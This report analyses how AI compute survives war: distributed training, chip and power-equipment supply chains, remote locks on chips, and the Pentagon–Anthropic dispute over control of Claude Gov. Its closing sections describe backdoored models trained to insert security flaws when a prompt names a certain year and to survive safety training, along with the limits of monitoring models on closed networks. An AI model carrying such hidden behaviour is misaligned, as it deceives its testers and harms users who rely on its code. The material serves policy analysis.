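| Average benchmark score | 64.4% | 64.1% | Real training of small models |
| Speed across four US regions | More than 10 times slower | About the same as at one site | Real run |

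The bandwidth figures are for a 5-billion-parameter model that takes one second per update. In the simulation of useful work, each chip fails about once a year, so one of the 1.2 million fails every 26 seconds. A modern operator would probably use software that drops failed chips, so 58 percent is a fairer baseline than 27 percent.

In the real run, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across the United States, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call their speed comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run with ordinary data parallelism would have reserved more bandwidth than they did. The result shows that Decoupled DiLoCo can work over existing connections, but not that ordinary data parallelism would be slow over dedicated fiber.

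An attack would also differ from the simulated failures, which disabled random chips temporarily, because a missile could permanently disable a whole site. Douillard reports that training continued after the loss of entire learners, so it should also survive the loss of a site if each site has its own learner. Losing two of eight equal sites would still slow the run by a quarter.

The builder would also have to protect the syncer. It runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, so a spare at another location would cost little compared with a spare cluster.

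### The cost of more copies

DiLoCo becomes less efficient as the number of separately trained copies grows. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy to eight has the same effect as dividing the amount of training calculation by 1.5. Epoch AI's simple extrapolation to 10,000 copies gives a factor of about 6. Both figures fit the rule

efficiency loss ≈ M^0.195,

where M is the number of copies. For 23 copies, the loss is a factor of about 1.8.

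At that rate, DiLoCo would waste about 45 percent of the computation in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example. The data centers and racks cost $240 billion, so that is equivalent to wasting more than $100 billion of equipment, while the fiber for full synchronization costs $410 million. A builder that can lay and protect the fiber should therefore synchronize after every batch. DiLoCo would be more useful as a fallback for when cables are down.

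Newer results suggest the loss may be smaller. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that training with eight learners roughly matched ordinary training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Their 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the ordinary version after a short training run, but slightly better after a run 50 times as long. With 16 learners, quality fell a little. These results are encouraging for a network of eight sites, but the models were far smaller than the most advanced ones.

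### Training over the public internet

Volunteers who train models over the public internet have much slower connections than a company with its own fiber. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such training run completed by early 2026. The model has 72 billion parameters, and anyone with the necessary hardware could help train it. An average of about 17 groups of chips contributed to each update.

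Each group trained alone for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so its chips were calculating 94.5 percent of the time. The groups needed upload speeds of only about 110 megabits per second, because they sent 64 of every 4,096 values and rounded each one to two bits. They kept the unsent values to add to later exchanges. A separate program tested the contributions to keep out faulty or dishonest ones. The finished model scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained in the usual way on nearly twice as much text.

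*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) used weaker hardware, mostly consumer GPUs that cannot hold a large model. It divided the model's layers into seven stages and gave each GPU only one. The GPUs sent data from stage to stage over the internet, compressed about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, 330 computers trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters at 63 percent of the efficiency of an H100 cluster. Computers joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run.

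Volunteers supplied most of the hardware, but the company Pluralis ran the programs that admitted them, monitored the run and saved its progress. The run was therefore not fully decentralized, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan use the term. They noted in 2025 that no training system had yet achieved full decentralization.

The Agora tests and one other project give some indication of how many participants a run can lose. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, Avraham and colleagues found that quality suffered only when fewer than about 85 percent of participants completed an exchange, and that it recovered fully once the failing participants were removed. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, simulated a different method on a very small model. Quality held up when 86 percent of updates arrived in time but fell sharply below about 60 percent. The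 exact thresholds may not apply to large models, but both results suggest that training suffers less from sites that are clearly gone than from many that respond late or only sometimes.

These runs remain tiny compared with commercial ones. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-based runs had used about 1,000 times less calculation than leading models such as Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. A common estimate of training calculation is

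6 × parameters × training tokens.

By this method, training Covenant-72B on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 was about 5 × 10²⁶, so the gap is still about a thousandfold. The gap with the newest models is harder to measure because developers rarely publish how much computation they used.

The difference in hardware is even larger. Each Covenant-72B group needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, so 17 groups with eight chips each would have had about 340 H100-equivalents in total. Colossus 2 has more than 4,000 times that capacity.

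A larger training run over the internet is already under way. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that an early run of a 100-billion-parameter model reached about 65 percent of the speed of a similar data center setup. This shows that the system works at this size, but gives little evidence of how good the finished model would be.

Epoch AI found that the computation used in decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, while that used for the leading models had grown fivefold per year. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considered this unlikely before 2030, because volunteers would struggle to assemble enough chips. Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, was the largest project of its kind. At its peak speed, it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, a twenty-fifth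 of the estimated total for training Grok 4.

Volunteers therefore could not replace a gigawatt campus that a country lost in a war. The methods would help more if the country still had a few dozen data centers with only ordinary connections between them.

### Pooling Europe's data centers

Europe has many separate clusters that are too small to train the most advanced models. *Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND study (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), examined whether distributed training could combine these clusters.

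Researchers found that training one model at many sites would help with both power supply and politics. Utilities can supply smaller sites more easily, and the sites can go through different countries' connection queues at the same time. More countries would also share the benefits of hosting the data centers, which should make it easier for them to agree.

However, distributed training does not provide more chips. The study estimates that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the start of 2026, compared with 1.4 million in the United States. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million worldwide at about the same time, so these totals appear to cover only some of the existing chips, and the ratio between them is more informative. Colossus 2 now has about 12 times the capacity that the study counted in all of Europe.

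Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect Europe to have about 3.2 million H100-equivalents by 2030 if it completes all confirmed and likely projects. Epoch AI thought the largest single training run might need 2.5 million by late 2027. Europe would have to devote most of its sites to one model for a run of that size, which would leave little capacity for inference.

Combining public supercomputers also creates a scheduling problem, because they usually put each job in a queue. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a system that accounts for these queues when it distributes the work. The paper also cites evidence that, when training runs on rented cloud machines across several continents, moving the data can cost more than renting the machines. A government that wants to pool scattered sites in a crisis would need to agree on priority access and data charges beforehand.

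If a network were spread across several European countries, an attacker would have to strike several countries, many of them in NATO, to destroy most of it. The RAND study does not rely on this military advantage.

### Inference and reinforcement learning

Inference is the easiest work to disperse, and it may take up a growing share of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page includes a May 2026 estimate that demand for AI output was growing much faster than supply.

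An operator can even divide one copy of a model between sites. Toth and Oprisa ran a model of nearly 76 billion parameters on three computers connected over the internet. Their design sends a whole passage of output through the sites at once, whereas an ordinary model must send each token through separately. The test measured speed and size but not the quality of a trained model. Most operators would be better off with a complete copy at each site.

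Reinforcement learning is the next easiest to spread across sites, because distant computers can produce the model's attempts at tasks using slightly outdated weights. These weights are often two to five updates old, according to Epoch AI. In the 2025 INTELLECT-2 run, the American company Prime Intellect combined the output of more than 800 computers to train a 32-billion-parameter model. The computers producing attempts did four times as much calculation as those updating the model.

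Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a similar system for home computers. The system produces a new version of its model about every ten minutes. A full copy is 9 gigabytes and would take about that long to download on a typical connection, so the system sends only the changes. The home computers never connect to one another, so the loss of one does not interrupt the rest.

The system still relies on a single GPU in a data center to update the model. In a larger version, an attacker could stop training by hitting the site that makes the updates, even if most of the computing capacity were elsewhere. The operator could guard against this by keeping a second cluster ready to take over the updates, which are the smaller part of the work.

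### What developers have done at full scale

Leading companies have already trained major models across more than one data center. Kryś and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, but the companies have not published the distances between the data centers. Sites a few kilometers apart would avoid many of the problems of a continent-wide network, but they might depend on the same substation.

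The best evidence for large-scale training over long distances is a May 2025 test of the method in which, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. It was not a complete training run for a new product. The 23-site network exists only as a calculation, based on equipment that companies can already buy. Its estimates of delays and fiber costs are fairly convincing because they follow from distance and data volume, but the calculation cannot show how often such a large system would break down.

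Developers have more experience with failures on a single campus. Avraham and colleagues point out that when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Developers deal with such failures by saving the run's state often, keeping spare machines ready and restarting from the last save.

The same approach should let a distributed run survive the loss of a site even without Decoupled DiLoCo. All the sites would stop at first. The operator could then remove the lost site from the group, divide its share of the data among the others and restart. With data parallelism, every remaining site has a full copy of the model, so the operator would lose the work done since the last save and the destroyed site's computing capacity.

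## Chips, power equipment and electricity

Dispersal and spare capacity help an owner survive the first attack. After that, much depends on how quickly the owner can replace what it lost. If an enemy keeps attacking at a steady rate, then in the long run

sites out of service = sites lost per year × years needed to replace each one.

Suppose an owner has fourteen sites, needs ten of them, and loses two a year. If replacing a site takes one year, twelve sites are working at any time. If it takes three years, only eight are working, and the system fails.

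All fourteen sites also depend on the same few suppliers, so war damage far from any data center could delay their chips. Chip factories use helium to cool their machines and prevent contamination, and the makers of advanced AI chips have no substitute for it. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the 2026 war damaged its gas plants at Ras Laffan. Before the war, Taiwan and South Korea got more than half of their helium from the Gulf, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026).

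Chipmakers kept working by drawing on their stocks and on contracts with other suppliers. In April, Epoch AI expected that even a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf, would probably not derail data center construction, though it could slow the work.

### Chips from Taiwan, memory from South Korea

An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply the processor with data very quickly. One factory makes the processor, another makes the memory, and a packaging plant joins them. A shortage at any stage delays the finished chip.

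The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia's and Google's AI chips. A 2024 study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated that Taiwan had 69 percent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors in 2022 and that South Korea had the rest. The often-quoted figure of 90 percent comes from their 2021 study, which estimated Taiwan's share at 92 percent in 2019. Both studies included processors for phones and other devices, so Taiwan's share of AI processors alone was probably higher. TSMC began making Nvidia processors in Arizona in 2025, but at first it had to send them to Taiwan for packaging.

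Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most high-bandwidth memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. Memory became scarce in late 2025. The IEA found that prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, so the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until late 2027.

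With stocks that low, a blockade of Taiwan or a war in Korea would soon stop deliveries of new AI chips almost everywhere. American data centers could keep running, but their owners could not expand them or replace destroyed chips.

### Transformers, switchgear and turbines

A data center also needs large transformers and switchgear, which directs the current and cuts it off when something fails. A site that generates its own power usually needs gas turbines too. Data Center Frontier's *New IEA Report Contrasts Energy Bottlenecks with Opportunities for AI* lists all three among the items in short supply.

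China, South Korea and several European countries are major makers of large transformers. Public estimates from 2025 suggest that the United States imports about 80 percent of those it buys. Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines: GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan. Turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

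The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 found that slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment were limiting growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The outlook projects that data centers will use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). In April the IEA had projected 950 terawatt-hours.

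*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) describes power grids as a tighter bottleneck than chips. It also reports 93 large AI sites with a total projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts. In April the IEA cited an estimate that the world could make enough high-bandwidth memory for about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year. Filling those sites would therefore take about two years of the world's memory output, and anyone replacing destroyed chips would have to compete with the sites for it.

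### Replacing a 100-megawatt site

If an attack destroyed an AI data center with 100 megawatts of IT power but left the land and the high-voltage line intact, a replacement would cost $4–5 billion at the IEA's price of $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt. To match Colossus 2's computing capacity per megawatt, it would need about 118,000 H100-equivalents, or 47,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips.

The table below uses the IEA's delivery times for transformers and turbines. The time for memory comes from *The IEA Weighs in*, currentclimatedp's newsletter summary of the April report. The construction time is bunker-builder Larry Hall's estimate for above-ground data centers. The other entries are rough estimates based on public figures from 2024 and 2025.

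| Item | Amount | Time | Main places of manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips with memory | About 47,000 | 1–2 years, because of memory | Taiwan, South Korea |
| Large transformers | 2 or 3 | 2–3 years | China, South Korea, Europe |
| Switchgear | Dozens of units | 1–3 years | Europe, East Asia, United States |
| Chillers and pumps | Dozens | About 1 year | United States, Europe, East Asia |
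| Building | About 330,000 square feet | 1.5–3 years | Built on site |
| Gas turbines, if the site has no grid power | 170–220 megawatts | About 5 years | United States, Germany, Japan |

The owner can order everything at once, so the slowest item determines when the site can reopen. For a site on the grid, the slowest item is most likely the transformers, and the site would reopen after about three years. Switchgear or construction could take just as long in a bad case. A site that relied on its own turbines would need about five years.

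If a drone burns only the transformers and the owner has no spares, $4–5 billion of equipment could stand idle for two years or more. Transformers of this size cost a few million dollars each, so a spare adds only about a thousandth to the price of the site. The owner should store the spare away from the site, or one attack could destroy both it and the transformer it is meant to replace.

Moving to a safer site could take even longer, because a new grid connection takes five to ten years in many countries. The old connection may be the most valuable thing left after an attack, which gives the owner a strong reason to rebuild on a site the enemy has already hit.

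A government that could move the order to the front of the queue might get the chips sooner, in months, because the memory for a 100-megawatt site is only 0.4 percent of a year's world output, or about a day and a half of production. Priority would help less after very large losses, since replacing 10 gigawatts would take about five months of the world's memory production. It would not help if the enemy had hit the chip factories.

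### What stockpiles and new suppliers cost

Stockpiling works best for equipment that is cheap, slow to replace and slow to become outdated. Transformers meet all three conditions. AI chips are also slow to replace, but they are expensive and become outdated quickly. In Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt network, the racks made up about five-eighths of the total cost. At that ratio, a full set of spare racks for the 100-megawatt site would cost about $2.5–3.1 billion. Epoch AI also estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40 percent a year, so a chip stored for two years would do about half as much work per watt as a new one. An owner that can afford spare chips is better off running them at another site.

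A second supplier helps only if it doesn't depend on the same source as the first. TSMC and Samsung are in different countries, but the loss of Qatari helium threatened both. Moving a processor to another manufacturer is also slow, because engineers have to adapt its design to the new manufacturer's process. For an advanced chip, that can take more than a year and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If the second supplier is in a rival country, the buyer may also worry about hidden switches in the hardware.

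Domestic factories protect the buyer against a blockade, but they are expensive and take years to build. TSMC plans to invest $165 billion in chip factories, packaging plants and a research center in Arizona. It announced the first factory in May 2020 and reached volume production in late 2024. That took more than four years, over twice the IEA's two-year estimate. A factory started after a war begins will probably produce nothing until the war is over.

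Developers can also write their software to run on several kinds of chip. Anthropic does this with chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so the loss of one supplier would not stop all its work. Each additional kind of chip requires more programming and testing. Portable software does not help a company that cannot legally buy any comparable chip, which would be Yandex's problem if it lost its Nvidia A100s.

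Older or weaker chips are easier to find but use more electricity. Huawei's Horinger campus needs about two and a half times as much power per calculation as Colossus 2. With chips as inefficient as Huawei's, the 100-megawatt site would do 40 percent of its former work, and matching its old output would take 250 megawatts. That would require more transformers and switchgear, which are already scarce. This option suits China, which has plenty of electricity, better than the United States.

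### The Defense Production Act

In a shortage of this kind, the American president can use Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to fill certain orders first. Title III lets the government pay to expand production, usually after the president determines that industry cannot do so in time on its own.

On April 20, 2026, President Donald Trump issued several such determinations. *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), published in the Federal Register, covers grid equipment, including transformers, substations, high-voltage circuit breakers and the special steel in transformer cores. It states that foreign competition, long production times and too much reliance on imports leave the country "vulnerable in the event of war, disaster, or economic disruption". It also authorizes the energy secretary to make purchases, promise future purchases and finance factories.

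A companion order, *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026), covers large-scale energy infrastructure. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) notes that the order identifies financing risks, regulatory delays and market barriers as obstacles.

These determinations give officials authority, but they still need money. *Trump’s DPA Play*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organization in Washington, identified three possible sources soon after the announcement:

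- **An earlier appropriation.** Congress had provided $1 billion for work under the act, but the government may already have committed part of it to a deal with the mining company MP Materials.
- **Regular appropriations for the next fiscal year.** The Pentagon asked for $30.4 billion for work under the act, nearly 100 times what Congress had provided for the current year, but only about $400 million of that would come this way.
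- **A separate budget bill.** The other $30 billion depended on a bill that the administration was still trying to get through Congress.

Congress had also given the Energy Department $375 million to expand American production of transformers and other grid equipment. The department could normally spend that money only on supporting work, such as analysis, and not on carrying out the determinations.

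The determinations alone may not end the shortage. President Joe Biden made similar ones in June 2022, which also covered transformers, but deliveries were still taking two to three years in 2026. It takes time to build factories and train workers, even when the government pays.

Title I could help sooner after an attack, because the government can use it to move a destroyed site's order ahead of others. In March 2026, Trump extended some of these powers to the Energy Department. But they do not bind a transformer factory in South Korea, and moving one customer's order forward delays another's.

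### Running a site without the grid

A data center with its own power plant can stay permanently disconnected from the grid, or it can connect to the grid and separate when the grid fails. To separate, the operator opens the circuit breaker at the substation. The site's generators must then match its demand at every moment. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down, and protective equipment may shut off the power.

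AI makes this balance hard to keep. When thousands of chips switch from calculating to exchanging data, their power demand drops almost at once. The IEA reports repeated swings in demand of more than half of a site's server capacity within a second. Turbines cannot adjust that quickly, so batteries have to absorb or supply the difference.

An isolated site also needs spare generators, because it cannot draw power from the grid while one is broken or under repair. The IEA calculates that a reliable gas-powered site needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses. If the 100-megawatt site draws 130 megawatts with its cooling, it needs 170 to 220 megawatts of turbines.

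A data center that generates its own power depends on fuel instead of the grid. At 40 percent efficiency, turbines producing 130 megawatts burn about 740,000 cubic meters of natural gas a day. A pipeline has to deliver this gas continuously, and an attacker can hit the pipeline or the compressors that push gas through it. If the site switched to diesel, it would need about 780,000 liters a day, enough to fill 26 large tanker trucks.

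Distant wars also affect fuel prices. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) reports that the war in the Middle East disrupted gas markets and raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions. Most nuclear reactors run for a year or more on one load of fuel, so they would not need daily deliveries. By the end of 2025, technology companies had agreements linked to 45 gigawatts of small reactors, but the IEA expects none to operate before about 2030.

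Most on-site gas power is still only planned. Currentclimatedp reports that developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site capacity but are building only 5.6, nearly all of it in the United States. The IEA found from satellite images that about a fifth of American projects had begun construction or at least cleared land. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site capacity to power data centers by 2030. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that all the world's AI data centers had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity in late 2025.

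### Power plants on Army bases

The US Army has begun offering land to companies that bring their own power. It issued a request for proposals on November 19, 2026, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reports that an earlier call for ideas from industry, which covered manufacturing as well as data centers, drew 200 proposals.

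Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, lists the nine sites:

- Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington
- Fort Bragg, North Carolina
- Fort Hood, Texas
- Fort McCoy, Wisconsin
- Fort Rucker, Alabama
- Pine Bluff Arsenal, Arkansas
- Blue Grass Army Depot, Kentucky
- Tooele Army Depot, Utah
- Sierra Army Depot, California

The Army's leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension, and companies have until January 18, 2027, to apply. The Army prefers "integrated power generation facility and commercial data center projects", according to the announcement quoted in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026). It will consider a power plant alone but reject a data center alone. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that companies must also be able to keep the base running for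 14 days if the public grid fails.

The conditions suggest that the Army wants electricity more than computing. A commercial plant large enough for an AI data center could supply a base during an emergency, and the company's customers would pay for most of it. The 14-day rule protects the base but does not guarantee that the data center will keep running. The arrangement could also put the company at risk in a war, because a plant that powers a military base may be a lawful target. Losing the plant would shut down the data center unless the grid could take over.

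### War and the slow grid as motives

Most American developers are building their own power plants because connecting to the grid is slow, not because they expect an attack. The IEA attributes the on-site gas projects to these delays, but doubts that building on site will always be faster, since turbines are scarce too. Most data center operators would still prefer a grid connection.

Electricity bills are another reason. In March 2026, major technology companies signed a White House pledge to build, bring or buy the power they need and to pay for the infrastructure that serves them. Sofi cites a calculation for PJM, the regional electricity market that serves 13 states and Washington, D.C. The market's payments to reserve future power supplies would have been about $6.5 billion, or almost 40 percent, lower without existing and expected data centers.

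War is a clearer motive in the Emirates, where officials added backup power and cooling to their plans after Iranian attacks. Fear of a war over Taiwan is one of the main reasons the United States supports chip factories at home. The motives for the April determinations and the Army's offer are mixed, since both would help the country endure an attack but also address shortages and slow connections that would exist in peacetime.

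Power equipment that a company buys to avoid waiting for a grid connection can also be useful in a war. PJM's region has 55 percent of American titanium production capacity and 31 percent of steel capacity, according to an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that Sofi cites. Developers plan 48.5 gigawatts of data centers there, about 30 percent of the region's peak demand in the summer of 2025. If arms factories needed more electricity in a major war, the government might order data centers to use less. Data centers with their own generators could keep running without taking power from the factories, but the government could not shut them down by cutting off their grid power.

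## Who can switch it off from afar

A data center with its own power plant does not need the grid, but someone outside may still be able to disable its chips or model remotely, either by switching them off or by restricting their use. In 2022, Russian soldiers took about $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that the dealer's company locked the machines remotely, so the thieves could not use them. Few armies would want to buy a tank that the seller could lock in the same way.

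In peacetime, a remote switch could stop a stolen AI chip or withdraw a dangerous model, but in a war an enemy could seize the switch, or a supplier could use it against its own customer. The chip maker, its government, the model's developer, or a commander in the field could hold the switch.

### Checking where a chip is

American export controls restrict which countries can buy advanced AI chips, but after a sale the government has little means of knowing where the chips went. Location verification would let the chip itself supply the answer. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

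maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within a 10-millisecond round trip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Network delays can only make the chip look farther away than it is. Timing replies to servers in several places can narrow the chip's location, often to a country, but does not show who is using the chip or for what.

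Supporters of mandatory location checks on AI chips consider them a small change. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the requirement, argues that software could add a location check because chips already report their temperature and power use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objects that a mandatory check would create new weaknesses in chips that the United States and its allies rely on.

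Those weaknesses are more serious in a lock that can stop a chip than in a check that only reports its location, because the lock gives a hacker more power. But in a war, a list of chip locations would also be valuable to an enemy. Although satellites can already find a gigawatt campus, the list could reveal the many small sites where an owner has dispersed its chips.

### Locks inside the chip

Some researchers would go further and build a lock into the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI chips on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Records that cloud companies already keep for billing got the best rating. Meters and locks on the chip got the third-best, which is for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

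In one design, each chip can do a set number of calculations, then stops until it receives a new license with a valid digital signature. Thousands of small security blocks would each check the license and control part of the chip's logic. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

Another design routes all of the AI chip's instructions and data through a single guard processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but if the guard processor fails, the chip fails too. Nobody has published how much this design would slow the chip down. The cheapest option would adapt counters already in the H100, but these are meant for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest protection against a determined opponent.

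If the lock used one-day licenses, a regulator could stop a misused cluster within a day, but a wartime attack that cut communications for two days would also stop every honest owner's chips. One-year licenses would let honest owners keep running through a long interruption, but the regulator might have to wait a year for a misused cluster to stop. Whoever controls the key that signs the licenses could also refuse to renew them for a whole country.

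Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop these locks, and that enough locked chips would come into use after another 4 years. If the work began now, the locks would be widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034. Chips installed before the locks are ready would not have them.

### China's questions and Nvidia's reply

China worried about such switches before any law required them. In the summer of 2025, the United States again allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip with reduced performance. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips had backdoor access, according to PC Gamer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that the regulator's concerns included "tracking and positioning" features. The regulator cited calls in the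 US Congress for location tracking, but published no technical evidence that the H20 contained a hidden switch.

Nvidia answered within a week, in English and Chinese. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He accepted optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone, but rejected controls that work without the owner's knowledge or consent.

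Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, because it wanted to sell chips in China and avoid new rules at home. Its security argument is still reasonable, since a switch that works on millions of chips would be a very valuable target for attackers. That is a reason not to build such switches, but it doesn't prove that none exists. A buyer cannot inspect 80 billion transistors, so it has to trust the maker or buy elsewhere.

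In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told Chinese companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for their market. China also wants to help its own chip makers, so fear of a hidden switch was probably only part of the reason. An American rule that every exported chip must report its location would strengthen that fear. The rule could make smuggling harder, but it could also give rivals another reason to build their own chips, which the United States could not control remotely.

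### The Chip Security Act

The main proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. It would make location verification a condition for exporting advanced AI chips. According to Legis1, a site that follows Congress, the Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to impose the requirement, and other security mechanisms could follow.

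A text the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) published that August allowed a year instead. It also covered transfers of chips within a foreign country and limited the requirement to technology that was feasible when the law took effect. A location check would not switch off a smuggled chip, so officials would still have to trace it or stop further sales to the buyer.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026 without recorded opposition. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The bill had not become law by mid-July. Senators planned to add it to the annual defense policy bill, but much was still "in flux", according to Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised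 for NDAA ride* (2026).

### A model on a closed network

The developer of a model that customers use over the internet can replace it overnight or close a customer's account, even if someone else makes the chips. The model runs in data centers that the developer or its cloud partner operates, and every request passes through them. In September 2022, Elon Musk used similar control over his Starlink satellite internet service when he refused Ukraine's request to activate it near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

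A closed military network removes most of that control. The developer delivers a copy of the weights, and the military or its contractor runs it on computers that outsiders cannot reach. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this arrangement for Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model for national security agencies:

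| | Claude over the internet | Claude Gov on a closed Pentagon network |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Anthropic can replace the model | The model stays the same until the military approves a new one |
| Testing | Anthropic decides when a model is ready | Cloud companies and the military also test each new model |
| Monitoring | Software can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene | Software records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see them and the software cannot intervene |
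| Limits on use | Contract and technical safeguards | Contract and the model's training |
| Withdrawal | Anthropic can end access | The military has to remove the model |

To correct Claude, Anthropic would have to train a new model and replace the old one completely, whereas an ordinary program can be patched. Anthropic also cannot see what military users ask, so it may never find out if someone on the network uses Claude in a way the contract forbids.

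This arrangement protects the military against a supplier that changes its mind. But if the developer discovers a dangerous fault in the model, it can only warn the military and offer a replacement.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic told the courts

Anthropic's contract terms for the military prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that new AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic offered to drop most of its other restrictions but refused to drop these two.

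On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of sensitive systems. He also told Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months, which suggests the Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately.

The Pentagon's case at first relied heavily on the danger of remote interference. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during combat. He declared on March 17 that such interference was reasonably likely. Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* reports that the department told the California court Anthropic might interfere if it felt its "red lines" were "being crossed".

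As evidence, he also said that Anthropic had told officials in December 2025 that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also pointed to an Anthropic executive who, while talking to a contractor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and the court record contains no sign that Anthropic tried to stop it.

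Anthropic denied that it could interfere. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a separate appeal in Washington, stated that the company had "no back door or remote kill switch" for models on secure government systems, and that its staff could not log in to change or stop a running model. Some of its engineers had security clearances and could work on these systems, but only with the department's permission and supervision. The company also offered to state in the contract that it had no veto over military operations.

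Anthropic had an interest in this account, but the government did not dispute its main technical claims in California. Michael's second declaration, a week after his first, dropped the claim that Anthropic could shut off Claude and instead discussed the risk from new versions. Government lawyers later wrote that access to a running model was not the department's "true concern". They said the department feared that Anthropic could deliver a "poisoned" replacement, with harmful behavior hidden in its training.

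In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behavior. Military testers could therefore approve a model without noticing that it would act differently in a situation they had not tried.

Any AI supplier could do the same, so this is hard to use against Anthropic in particular. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings users cannot inspect, but argued that it could not trust the company. Judge Rita Lin wrote that sabotage would ordinarily be a surprising end to months of "cordial" negotiations. Anthropic argued in its Washington appeal that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the department's terms.

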